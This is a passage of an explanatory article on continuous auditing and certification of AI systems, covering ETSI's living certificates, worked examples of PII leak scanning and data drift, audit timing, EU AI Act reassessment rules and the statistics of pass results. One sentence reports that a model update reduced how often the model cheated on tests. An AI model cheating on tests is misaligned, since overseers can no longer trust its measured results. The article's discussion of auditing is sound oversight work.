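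A bank that receives a self-assessed "conformant" status has only a supplier's statement, with better paperwork than usual.

The certification path could lead to what ETSI calls a "living certificate". The certifier's software would keep reading the provider's evidence and could renew or revoke the certificate automatically. The provider would be liable for supplying the evidence and keeping it intact, and the certifier for applying the decision rules correctly and impartially. A living certificate could lapse within days of a failed measurement, whereas more than a year can pass between a certifier's visits under the ISO/IEC 42001 rules.

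The provider would still take the measurements, so a living certificate is only as reliable as the data the provider sends. *Towards a Risk-Based Continuous Auditing-Based Certification for Machine Learning* (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2023), which describes an early version of the certification method, proposed that an auditor inspect the measurement software and take a cryptographic fingerprint of it, so that any later alteration would show. This protects an approved measurement method from tampering, but someone still has to judge whether that method is any good.

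### Worked example: leaked personal data

ETSI's specification includes two invented examples. In the first, which is close to the bank's case, a company called ACME Support Solutions sells an assistant that summarises customers' support tickets and drafts replies. The risk is that names, email addresses or phone numbers end up in the assistant's summaries or logs.

The company starts from the EU's data protection law and the AI Act's article on robustness. It files the problem under privacy and accountability and writes the requirement "No clear-text PII in answers or logs" (PII is personally identifiable information). The metric is the proportion of outputs and log entries in which a scanner detects PII, and the limit is 0.5%. The scanner uses a language model to recognise names and searches for patterns such as phone numbers. It runs every week and whenever the company deploys a new version,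 and the company keeps the results for 180 days. In the July 2025 report the rate is 0.3%, so the assistant passes with the status "conformant".

The requirement allowed no leaks, but the metric allows the scanner to flag 0.5% of entries. ETSI explains that a limit of zero is often impractical because scanners raise false alarms. But the allowance also covers real leaks. If the assistant produced 10,000 entries in July, the scanner flagged 30 of them, or 0.3%. The assistant would pass whether those 30 were product names that look like surnames or customers' phone numbers. Somebody could read all 30 in less than an hour to check.

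The scanner also misses some leaks. If it catches only half of them and raises no false alarms, a measured rate of 0.3% means a true rate of 0.6%, which is over the limit. ETSI's own rules require the company to identify this uncertainty, but the example's entry for the scanner gives no error rate. Even a perfect scanner would have to check enough entries for a measured rate of 0.3% to show that the true rate is within the limit.

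The choice of 0.5% also needs a reason, and the example offers only that the engineering team documented it as an acceptable risk. Paul and Nandy propose a formula for deriving a threshold when a higher score is better:

threshold = max(floor, baseline − tolerated drop)

The baseline is the performance the provider claims in its technical documentation, and the floor comes from a published benchmark or standard. Suppose the software firm claims that its filter blocks 96% of attacks, tolerates a drop of 3 percentage points, and takes a floor of 90% from a benchmark. Subtracting 3 from 96 gives 93%, which is above the floor, so the threshold is 93%. If the firm had claimed only 91%, subtracting 3 would give 88%, so the threshold would be the 90% floor. People still have to choose the baseline, the tolerated drop and the floor, but an auditor can see and object to these choices.

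### Worked example: drifting sales data

In the second example, ACME Retail Analytics forecasts the coming week's sales of thousands of products for an online shop. It trained its model on past sales, so the forecasts may go wrong if customers change their behaviour. Every day, software compares recent data with the training data using the *Population Stability Index* (PSI), a measure that banks have long used to check their credit-scoring models.

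To calculate the index for one variable, the software divides the variable's range into bins. It then finds the share of the training data in each bin, *q*, and the share of the live data, *p*:

PSI = Σ (p − q) · ln(p / q)

A bin adds nothing when its two shares are equal and a positive amount when they differ, because p − q and ln(p / q) always have the same sign. A rise in one bin's share therefore can't cancel out a fall in another's.

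Suppose the variable is the price of the products sold, and the company chose four price bands that each held a quarter of the training data. Customers have since moved towards expensive products:

| Price band | Training share (q) | Live share (p) | p − q | ln(p / q) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.916 | 0.137 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
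| Third | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.588 | 0.118 |
| **Total** | | | | | **0.266** |

The total rounds to 0.27, the value in ETSI's example. By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means the data are stable, 0.1 to 0.25 means moderate drift, and anything higher means major drift. ACME set its limit at 0.20. According to the August 7 report, the index had been over the limit for three consecutive days. The report changes the system's status to "non-conformant (temporary)" and sets a deadline of August 15 for the company to retrain the model on recent data and update how it scales the inputs.

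The bands are only a convention. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) notes that such rules of thumb are hard to justify statistically, although ordinary significance tests also have problems with the very large samples that banks use.

With small samples, the index can exceed 0.20 even when nothing has changed. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, drew daily batches of records from the reference dataset itself, so there was no drift, and applied the 0.20 limit for 30 simulated days. The index raised false alarms on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 29 days with 100, on fewer than two with 200, and on none with 300 or more. The experiment used ten bins and a single dataset, so the safe sample size will differ elsewhere. However, a shop that sells a few dozen units of a product a day should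 not calculate this index daily for each product.

A more basic limitation is that the index measures whether the data have changed, while the shop wants to know whether the forecasts are still accurate. du Pisanie and colleagues explain that banks accept the substitute because a credit model predicts whether a customer will default within, for example, twelve months. The bank has to wait a year to learn whether the prediction was right, and the index provides an earlier warning. ACME's forecasts cover one week, so it can compare them with actual sales the following week, which would be better evidence than the index.

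The index can also stay low while a model gets worse. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) reports an experiment that gradually weakened the relationship between two variables in simulated data. The classifier's precision fell substantially, but two standard monitors that check one variable at a time did not reliably raise an alarm. The experiment did not include the Population Stability Index, but the index has the same limitation when calculated separately for each variable. For example, customers could buy the same mix of products at the same mix of prices and still respond differently to discounts.

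The follow-up step may not show whether ACME's repair worked. Once the company retrains the model on August's data, those data become the new reference, so the index will fall almost automatically. The next report will probably show a pass even if the new forecasts are no better than the old ones.

### Requirements that resist a number

ETSI's scoping rules exclude some requirements before measurement begins. A law or guideline should enter the conformity specification only if somebody can derive metrics from it and audit it continuously. Any risk the company decides to accept also drops out of the assessment. A "conformant" status therefore covers only what the company could measure and chose to measure. Knoblauch (2023), one of the method's developers, acknowledged in the talk *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment* that operationalisation can be subjective, that some manual assessment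 remains, and that some important aspects of quality are not measurable.

Fairness is often the first requirement people try to measure, and there are many metrics to choose from. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic checks on a small credit-scoring model. Before training, the ratio between age groups was 0.286, below the minimum of 0.50, so the check failed. The researchers then adjusted the data to reduce the gap between men and women. After training, that gap was 1.2 percentage points and accuracy was 79.5%, so both checks at that stage passed. Neither check measured the age disparity, which remained. The age failure was still listed as an open problem, but a reader who saw only the latest results would have seen two passes.

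The same case shows that passing or failing can depend on the exact definition of a measure. The paper reports a ratio between the sexes of 0.818, which passes its minimum of 0.80, but its breakdown by group gives 0.787, which would fail.

An assistant that writes letters is harder to measure, because it makes no yes-or-no decisions to count. Paul and Nandy used eight measurable features as a proxy for bias in the wording of answers, including how cautious an answer is, how strongly it recommends something and how hard it is to read. They sent a company's advisory chatbot 500 queries that differed only in what they implied about the customer, and three of the eight features varied significantly with the customer's characteristics. This was a gain for the company, which had done no bias testing. But Paul and Nandy call the eight features a deliberate simplification that will miss other biases.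 For example, the bank's assistant could write to every customer in the same tone and at the same reading level, and still mention compensation less often to customers who write in poor English.

A second AI model can also judge each answer against the written requirement. Dussert tried this with four small language models and 49 examples that already had human labels. The models agreed with the labels between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time, and changing the order of the questions reduced one judge's agreement by up to 25 percentage points. Dussert chose models that could run on a laptop, so larger models may well do better. Dussert also proposes using several judges and sending the cases on which they disagree to a person, but has not yet tested whether disagreement identifies the cases that need human review.

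The AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system and intervene. One way to test this is to plant drafts with known errors and count how many the bank's employees catch. The software firm could also easily measure the share of drafts that employees open before sending, but this is less direct because they can open a draft without reading it. The share they correct is also less direct, because a low figure could mean that the drafts are good or that nobody is paying attention. However, planted drafts only test attention to the kinds of errors that somebody thought to plant. They also don't show whether an employee who disagrees with the assistant feels free to overrule it when there are 200 complaints in the queue.

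Safety culture, the way people in an organisation usually deal with risk, is even harder to measure. The bank could count the problems that employees report each month. But a rise might mean that the assistant is getting worse or that employees have become more willing to speak up, and these call for opposite responses from management. If managers set a target for fewer reports, the number of reports will probably fall whether or not the number of problems does.

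Periodic human review can cover much of what these proxies leave out. The software firm and the bank could list every requirement that has no metric, or only a weak one, and give each an owner and a review date. Every quarter, a reviewer could read a hundred cases from the customer's first complaint to the final letter, including cases that passed every automatic check. If the reviewer found leaked phone numbers in entries the scanner had passed, the firm would have to correct the metric as well as the leak. The reviewer could also interview employees without their managers present and ask when they last overruled the assistant and what happened next.

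The results of such reviews go out of date, as those of any point-in-time work do, but they are still better evidence about culture than a daily count of reports. The assessment report should list the requirements that only people review, with the date of each one's last review, so that readers don't assume "conformant" covers them.

### Evidence from real use

CABCA began in cloud security. Knoblauch and Großmann describe a pilot with banking industry partners, in which two services let banks and regulators exchange sensitive personal data. Software collected evidence from both services and checked it against part of a standard list of security controls, and the pilot's certifying body issued a certificate after a successful evaluation. They conclude that the pilot confirmed the approach was technically workable. They also note that security standards for cloud services were already well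 established, while quality standards for machine learning were only emerging.

For machine learning itself, they reported an initial technical demonstration and planned a pilot with image recognition for maintaining energy infrastructure. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems* (2025) describes a proof of concept that applied part of a questionnaire on AI in medical devices to a system that answers questions about medical images. *Automating Lifecycle Compliance* (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2026) extends the framework to general-purpose models.

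Much of this work comes from people with a stake in the method. Knoblauch and Großmann work at Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute that, according to its *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act*, played a key role in writing the specification. ETSI (2026) names Großmann as chair of the working group responsible for it. Companies have also started to sell the method. Knogin's *ETSI CABCA AI System Quality Audit* advertises software that implements it, but an advertisement is little evidence of whether the software finds faults.

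Paul and Nandy provide a more informative comparison, although they tested their own framework of 43 automatic checks and not ETSI's method. They applied it to two companies' systems that experts had also audited by hand. Both approaches found the same eight problems in the advisory chatbot and the same four in a system that writes marketing texts. One of the chatbot's problems was that the company had rebuilt its document collection three times in six weeks without reassessing it, and the rate of made-up answers had risen from 3.2% to 7.1%.

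The manual audit of the chatbot took 72 hours. The automated one took 18, and people spent 14 of those reviewing the failures the software had flagged. Paul and Nandy don't say how long they spent writing the checks. Automation removed most of the work of collecting evidence, but a company that adopts it will still need people who can decide what a failed check means.

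## Deciding when to check again and when a result lapses

Software can scan the assistant's drafts for leaked phone numbers every week at almost no cost, but work that needs people is expensive to repeat. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI models. They estimate very roughly that even the least demanding audit would take several weeks to a few months and cost $300,000 to $600,000. No company will pay for that every month, so somebody has to decide what to check often, what to check rarely, and which events should prompt an earlier check.

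### Four ways to time a check

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether an AI system may operate, distinguishes four activities by what each can establish. A *calendar review*, held when evidence or permission to operate reaches its expiry date, establishes whether it is still current. In *continuous monitoring*, software compares measurements with preset limits, which shows when a measurement crosses a limit but not whether the safeguards work. In a *scheduled challenge*, testers deliberately cause a failure to see whether the safeguards and monitors respond. An *event-triggered reassessment* follows an event such as a change, an incident or an alarm, and establishes whether particular evidence still holds.

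Monitoring, testing, triggered reassessment and calendar reviews each miss some problems, so an organisation needs more than one of them. If monitoring shows no fraud complaints, the fraud filter may be working or the complaint counter may be broken. A tester can check the counter by submitting a fake complaint. Triggered reassessment is fast, but only if somebody notices the trigger. A yearly review can find changes that nobody reported, but it may find them eleven months late.

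Brundage and colleagues propose matching how often something is checked to how fast it changes. An AI company's governance, safety culture and security change slowly, so auditors can examine them in depth once or twice a year. Each training run, release or incident can trigger its own review. A model's responses, its configuration and its users' behaviour can change on any day, so software should monitor them continuously and raise an alert when they move outside the limits the auditors accepted.

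Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the speed of change can't be the only consideration. The greeting in the bank's letters may change every week without harm, whereas a rare change to the fraud filter could cost customers their savings. Srivastava starts from the possible harm and sorts the ways a system can cause it into four tiers. The top tier covers serious harm where the safeguards are unproven, the evidence is out of date or the damage may occur before anyone detects it. This tier requires daily automatic checks, a weekly review by a person, a monthly retest of the safeguards and permission to operate that expires after 90 days. In the bottom tier, the automatic checks are monthly, the reviews and retests are yearly, and permission lasts 365 days.

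These intervals are illustrative and untested. Srivastava's only worked case is an invented customer-service agent that issues refunds. Srivastava lists seven hypotheses for future study, including that sorting by consequence prevents more harm than spreading the same effort evenly. A bank can use the scheme's structure, but it needs its own reasons for the numbers. American banks cannot take the numbers from their supervisors' latest guidance on model risk, issued in April 2026, because it excludes generative and agentic AI, as Srivastava points out.

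### How quickly an audit goes out of date

A simple model gives a feel for the numbers. Suppose that material changes, meaning changes large enough that an earlier conclusion may no longer hold, arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year. Suppose also that each audit is correct, takes no time, and describes the system until the next material change. The chance that no change has arrived *t* years after an audit is e^(−λt). If audits are *T* years apart, averaging that chance over the interval gives the share of time in which the latest audit still describes the system:

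share = (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

With six material changes a year, the results are:

| When audits happen | λT | Share of time the latest audit is current |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 6 | 17% |
| Quarterly | 1.5 | 52% |
| Monthly | 0.5 | 79% |
| Finished two weeks after every change | n/a | 81% |

The last row needs a different calculation. At six changes a year, the average wait for the next change is 8.7 weeks. The result is then out of date for two weeks while the assessors work, so it is current for 8.7 / (8.7 + 2) = 81% of the time. This assumes that the assessors include any change that arrives during those two weeks in the same reassessment. This schedule is slightly better than monthly audits and needs only about five reassessments a year, less than half the work.

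Reassessing only when something changes depends on the bank learning of every change. If it hears about only half of them, a result still lasts 8.7 weeks on average, but the next change the bank hears about comes after 17.3 weeks, and the reassessment takes two more. The share of time with a valid result falls to 8.7 / 19.3 = 45%, which is worse than with quarterly audits. If the bank also runs an audit whenever three months have passed without one, the share rises to 66%. Combining triggers with calendar dates is therefore safer than using triggers alone for anyone who relies on other companies to report their changes.

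Slow reporting also lowers the calendar figures. METR's auditor signed its report four and a half months after the date it described. Even a one-month delay between test and report multiplies each figure by e^(−0.5), or 0.61, which would cut the figure for monthly audits from 79% to 48%.

The rate of six changes a year is an assumption, and real systems vary widely. One company in Paul and Nandy's study rebuilt its chatbot's document collection three times in six weeks. If every rebuild was material and that pace continued, there would be 26 material changes a year, and quarterly audits would be current 15% of the time. If a tool with a fixed model and fixed instructions changed once every two years, a yearly audit would be current 79% of the time.

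Suppliers often announce releases in advance, so changes also don't arrive purely at random. An auditor who knows the release date can test just afterwards and do better than the formula predicts. The model also underestimates the value of an out-of-date audit by treating it as worthless. A test of the fraud filter may still be valid after a change to the tone of the bank's letters.

### Results that name their conditions

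The auditor has to record what each conclusion of an audit depends on in order to keep the parts that still hold after a change. In what Brundage and colleagues call *live certification*, each certificate lists the conditions it rests on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the system, and specifies which changes would require a new evaluation. The company keeps its record of those conditions current and warns the auditor of planned changes. When a condition no longer holds, the certificate is flagged or downgraded until someone has reviewed the change.

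Under live certification, a certificate can lapse when there is a new model version that nobody has measured yet. ETSI's "living certificate" responds only to failed measurements. Responding to new versions as well is a sensible precaution when the measurements cover only part of what matters.

Brundage and colleagues mention a related rule in information security, where certified organisations must keep their controls working and correct weaknesses as conditions change. In aviation, an organisation must apply to amend its approval if it no longer meets the requirements after a change. AI systems change much more often than aircraft operators do, so a certificate that lapsed at every change would be suspended most of the time, and customers would learn to ignore the suspensions. Brundage and colleagues therefore caution auditors against overreacting.

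Srivastava suggests one way to keep the response in proportion. Every piece of evidence lists the components it depends on and how strongly. The effect of a change then depends on the strength of that link and the size of the change:

| How much the evidence depends on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| To a relevant degree | No effect | Review | Retest |
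| Only at the edges | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. "Retest" means the evidence can support existing use until a stated deadline but cannot justify new decisions. "Invalid" means the evidence no longer supports the claim, and the people who authorised the system must look at it again.

Suppose the software firm has shown that the assistant sends 98% of fraud complaints to a human. That result depends critically on the model and the instructions but barely on the template for the letters, so the firm needs to retest after a minor model update but not after a minor change to the template. The firm's evidence on how securely it stores customers' data does not depend on the model and remains valid after either change.

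Somebody has to label each change before the table can be used, and a supplier's version number is a poor guide to a change's size. Claude Fable's version number rose only from 5.1 to 5.2, yet peralice found a large drop in how often the model cheated. Many small changes can also add up to a large one. Srivastava does not model this and leaves each organisation to set its own cumulative limit, such as a retest after every tenth patch. The scheme works only if the list of dependencies is complete. If a software firm doesn't know that its fraud filter uses the same model as the drafts, it will keep relying on old evidence about the filter after that model changes.

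### What European law treats as a new system

The EU's AI Act combines a check before sale with monitoring afterwards. In *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021) identified these two as the main enforcement mechanisms in the law's first draft, and read it as a plan for a Europe-wide system of AI auditing. The final Act requires a new conformity assessment after any *substantial modification* of a high-risk system.

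According to a guide by AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, a modification is substantial if it changes the system's intended purpose, or if the provider had not foreseen or planned it and it may affect compliance, as with a new software architecture. Under the Act, changes to a system that continues to learn in use do not count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance and documented them at the first assessment.

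*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a clear hypothetical case in which a retailer has a tool that passed its assessment for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer then starts using the tool to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. If the first assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are likely to be a substantial modification.

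Schnurr's harder cases look more like ordinary maintenance. The retailer might use the unchanged tool for every job it advertises, retrain it on the latest twelve months of applications, or lower the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings menu. Or the vendor might replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one that significantly alters the tool's accuracy. Even replacing the model is not automatically a substantial modification, because that depends on whether the first assessment anticipated such an update.

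A provider therefore has a reason to anticipate as many changes as possible in its first assessment. Schnurr observes that the breadth of that assessment is a strategic choice that determines who has to reassess what later. A plan worded as "We will update the model from time to time" would cover almost any change. A plan protects users only if it also specifies which tests an update must pass, so that an update that fails them falls outside the plan. In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

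Certificates under the Act also expire. *Article 44*, as published online by the European Commission, limits them to five years for AI connected with products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices, and four years for the sensitive uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and education. The outside body that issued a certificate can suspend or withdraw it sooner if the system stops meeting the requirements.

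Most systems on the Act's own list will never have such a certificate. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that providers of all listed systems except biometric ones must assess themselves. Self-assessment requires only a one-time assessment of the provider's quality management, with no later surveillance, while the route through an outside body includes surveillance and further tests of the system. Jacobs and colleagues work for Germany's accreditation body and so may favour outside assessment, but their description of the two procedures is accurate. A hiring tool's assessment therefore has no expiry date, and the procedure doesn't require another one unless somebody declares a substantial modification.

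*Post-market monitoring* is supposed to fill that gap. The provider must collect information about how its high-risk system performs in use and evaluate whether the system still complies. It must also include a monitoring plan in the technical documentation. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, gives the Commission until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a template for these plans. Until then, providers have to decide for themselves what to measure and how often.

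The Omnibus also postponed the main high-risk requirements to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI connected with regulated products. *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, says that the monitoring duty has applied to many of those product-related systems since August 2, 2026. The legal text partly supports this, because the postponement covers only three sections of the Act, none of which contains the monitoring duty. But those sections include the rule that determines which systems are high-risk, so it is hard to see how a provider could be sure before 2028 that the duty applies to it.

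The Omnibus brought the procedure for AI in regulated products closer to continuous assurance. Jacobs and colleagues had warned that the Commission's first proposal would add an audit of the provider's quality management but remove the required checks on the AI system's own documentation. The final text keeps those checks and adds the audit and continuing surveillance.

Another provision gives companies a reason to play down changes to their systems. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply stay outside the Act unless their designs change significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A company that sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore avoid the requirements as long as it can describe every later update as insignificant.

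None of this is likely to settle the matter for the bank, because the Act's list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but probably not systems that draft replies to complaints. The bank and the software firm will have to define "substantial modification" in their contract.

### Changes approved in advance

American medical device law offers a model for such a contract. A device maker normally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed the maker to submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the changes it describes without applying again.

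The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. In a plan, the maker first describes the specific changes it intends to make, which should not alter the device's intended use. It then sets out a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it against preset criteria and releasing the update. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect.

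In February 2020, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff capture usable ultrasound images of the heart, together with a change control plan. This was almost three years before Congress wrote such plans into law.

The regulator approves a method of changing the device as well as the device itself, before anyone is in a hurry to release an update. The bank could similarly allow the software firm to rewrite the assistant's instructions without asking, provided that every draft in a fixed test still mentions the right to appeal and at least 98% of test complaints about fraud reach a human. Giving the assistant a new tool would need fresh approval. The firm doesn't know what the model provider's next model will be, but it can specify the tests that any new model has to pass.

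Such a plan has limits even if everyone follows it. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, and a second system, from another vendor, uses the score to set the sensitivity of its alarms after surgery. The first vendor recalibrates its model under a change plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarms may now work less well, even though nobody changed them, because their vendor tuned them to the old scores. A change plan should therefore list who uses the system's output, so that the maker knows whom to warn.

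### How large a change has to be

In accounting, an error is material if it could influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts, and auditors set a monetary threshold for this at each company. Brundage and colleagues note that AI auditing has no equivalent consensus on what should trigger recertification, such as how much a model's capabilities must change.

A threshold can be set for a single claim about a single use. Suppose the bank requires that at least 95% of fraud complaints reach a human. An update that lowers the figure by two percentage points leaves the system above that threshold if the last audit found 99%, but not if it found 96%. How large a change must be to count as material therefore depends on how close the system already was to its limit, and two customers of the same software firm can reasonably reach different conclusions about the same update.

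Some changes should count as material regardless of test scores. When the assistant gains access to account balances, its results on the old tests may not change, because none of those tests involved account balances. The same is true when the bank starts to use it for a new group of customers or a new purpose.

A general-purpose model has no single use from which to derive a threshold. Schnurr notes that general-purpose systems usually lack a first assessment that defines an intended purpose, so there is no baseline for comparison. A provider's customers may include a bank, a games company and a hospital, and the provider can't know which of them is close to a limit. An update can improve a model at one task and make it worse at another, so the average over many tasks may barely change while one customer's results get much worse. Any universal threshold, such as a five-point change on a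 standard benchmark, would trigger pointless reassessments for some customers and miss serious changes for others.

As a reasonable compromise, the software firm can run a few hundred test complaints after every change, however small, and begin a more expensive full reassessment if any result moves close to its limit. Nobody then has to argue about whether an update is "major", but the approach relies heavily on those few hundred complaints to reveal problems.

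### Tests go out of date too

An unchanged system can need a new assessment because its old test has stopped measuring anything useful. The clearest recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model fixes real problems in open-source software. OpenAI released it in August 2024, and AI companies used it widely to report their models' progress. Eighteen months later, OpenAI advised people to stop relying on it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

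SWE-bench Verified had two problems. Some of its tasks and solutions had appeared in models' training data, so a good score could reflect memory, and some of its tests rejected correct answers. OpenAI examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of them, or at least 16% of all tasks. The best models were then scoring 80.9%, so the faulty tasks could account for most of their remaining failures. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, also labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

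The faulty tests had been there from the beginning, but they mattered more as models improved. If 16% of the tasks have faulty tests, they distort the result somewhat when a model fails half the tasks, but they can account for most of the failures when it fails only a fifth. A test that was good enough for last year's model may therefore be useless for this year's, even if nobody has leaked the answers.

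OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI later reported that the best models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If an assurance programme had based a three-year certificate on SWE-bench Pro, rising scores would have used up most of the benchmark's room for measuring improvement within the first year.

The bank's tests can become less useful in the same way on a smaller scale. If the software firm adjusts its instructions until the assistant handles the same 300 complaints correctly, the score will rise faster than the quality of the letters. Real complaints also change as the bank introduces new products and fraudsters invent new tricks. The bank could keep some test complaints secret from the firm and replace a quarter of the set every three months with recent cases. It should run the outgoing and incoming cases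 on the same version of the assistant at least once, so that it can tell whether a lower score means a worse assistant or a harder test.

### A timetable for the complaints assistant

The following schedule is a starting point for the bank. The intervals are judgements, like Srivastava's.

| What to check | Regular schedule | What brings the check forward |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked personal data, misrouted fraud complaints, drafts that employees rewrite | Daily or weekly, by software | A figure crosses its limit |
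| Whether the filter and the employees catch planted cases | Monthly | A change to the filter or to staffing |
| The assistant's results on the full test set | Whenever three months pass without a full test | A new model, new instructions or new documents, with the test finished within two weeks |
| New tools, customer groups or purposes | None | Any such proposal, with the test finished before launch |
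| A hundred complete cases, and interviews with employees | Quarterly | A serious complaint |
| The software firm's management and security | Yearly | A new owner, a security incident or a different model provider |
| The test set itself | A quarter of the cases replaced every three months | A leak, or scores close to the maximum |

The three-monthly test can also show how well the triggers work. Each time, the bank should list the changes since the last test and compare them with those the software firm reported. If the firm reported three and the bank finds a fourth, the triggers missed a quarter of the changes. In the model above, with six changes a year and reassessments triggered only by reported changes, missing a quarter would reduce the time the results are current from 81% to 64%. The bank would then have good reason to ask for better notice of changes before paying for more audits.

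## Telling a real change from chance

Under its timetable, the bank brings a check forward when a figure crosses its limit, but chance can also push a figure over the limit or keep it under. Even if neither the assistant nor the complaints changed, the number of personal data leaks would vary by a few from month to month. Before the bank pays for a reassessment or accepts a pass, it needs to know how large a difference chance alone could produce.

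### How many outputs a pass needs

ETSI's example of a pass is a measured leak rate of 0.3% against a limit of 0.5%. The sample report gives the rate, the limit and the result, but not the number of outputs the scanner checked. Suppose it checked 1,000, found three leaks and made no mistakes. An assistant with a true rate of 0.7% would produce three leaks or fewer in about 8% of such samples, so an assistant over the limit could plausibly get this result.

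Statisticians usually express this with a *one-sided 95% upper bound*, the highest true rate at which a count this low would still turn up 5% of the time. A sample supports a pass if its upper bound is below the limit:

| Outputs checked | Leaks found | Measured rate | Upper bound | Supports a limit of 0.5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 0% | 0.50% | Barely |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.78% | No |
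| 3,700 | 11 | 0.3% | 0.49% | Barely |
| 10,000 | 30 | 0.3% | 0.41% | Yes |

The last three samples would all produce the same report, "0.3%, limit 0.5%, pass", but the sample of 1,000 doesn't prove the pass. When a sample has no leaks, the upper bound is about 3 divided by the number of outputs, a shortcut called the rule of three.

A test can fail to show that the assistant meets the limit without showing that it exceeds it. The matching lower bound for three leaks in 1,000 is about 0.08%, so the true leak rate could also be far below the limit. The report therefore needs a third status besides "pass" and "fail", such as "undecided", and the bank and the software firm should agree in advance what happens when a result is undecided.

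These bounds assume that the outputs are a random sample and that one leak does not make another more likely. If a single faulty template caused all 30 leaks in one afternoon, the 10,000 outputs contain much less information than the table suggests.

### When the scanner makes mistakes

A scanner that misses leaks makes the measured rate too low, and a larger sample does not correct this. If the scanner finds 60% of leaks and raises no false alarms, a measured rate of 0.3% means a true rate of 0.3% / 0.6 = 0.5%, which equals the limit.

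There is a standard correction for both kinds of mistake, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI models that grade other models' answers:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of real leaks that the scanner flags, and specificity is the share of clean outputs that it doesn't flag. Suppose the scanner flags 60% of leaks and wrongly flags one clean output in 1,000, which is a specificity of 99.9%. For a measured rate of 0.3%, the formula then gives a true rate of 0.33%. If the scanner wrongly flags three in 1,000, the formula gives a true rate of zero, because false alarms alone would explain every flag. When leaks are this rare, a very small difference in specificity can change whether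 the assistant passes.

The sensitivity and specificity are also estimates. If the software firm plants 50 leaks and the scanner finds 30, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 46% to 72%, so a measured 0.3% could mean a true rate of 0.41% or 0.65%. Lee and colleagues therefore give a confidence interval that accounts for both this uncertainty and the sampling error. In one of their examples, with a fairly inaccurate judge, it took about 200 human-labelled cases to narrow the interval to 10 percentage points, which is 20 times the bank's limit.

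The correction works badly with a weak detector. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the corrected estimate's variance grows with 1 / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)². For a scanner with near-perfect specificity, that factor is 2.8 at 60% sensitivity and 25 at 20% sensitivity.

The bank cannot rely on published error rates for a scanner, because they differ enormously for the same product. Presidio, Microsoft's open-source scanner, caught all the personal data in *Redacting Personal Data* (2026), a test on a sample program that turns CVs into profiles. *Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) measured 89% on tidy text and 78% on messy text with typos, abbreviations and missing punctuation, where the figure for place names was 46%. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested Presidio on AI-written records in 25 languages. It found 7% of the most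 sensitive items, which include details of health and religion, while two large language models found 74% and 77%. Customers' complaints are probably closer to the messy text than to the CVs.

False alarms vary just as much. In Zafar and Nowaczyk's test on texts full of personal data, about a quarter of Presidio's flags were wrong. Where real cases are rarer, a larger share of flags will be false. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) describes a scan of a huge collection of training text that flagged 1,275,862 phone numbers. The researchers expected about 278,000 of them to be real.

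A reviewer can rule out false alarms by reading the flagged outputs, but missed leaks are harder to find because nobody knows which outputs contain them. The firm can plant known leaks in realistic complaints, or have people read a random sample of the outputs that the scanner passed.

### The cost of looking every week

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing is wrong. If the bank runs such a test every week on fresh data, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. If it tests ten metrics each week, it should expect about 26 false alarms a year. Employees who investigate the first few and find nothing will probably stop investigating.

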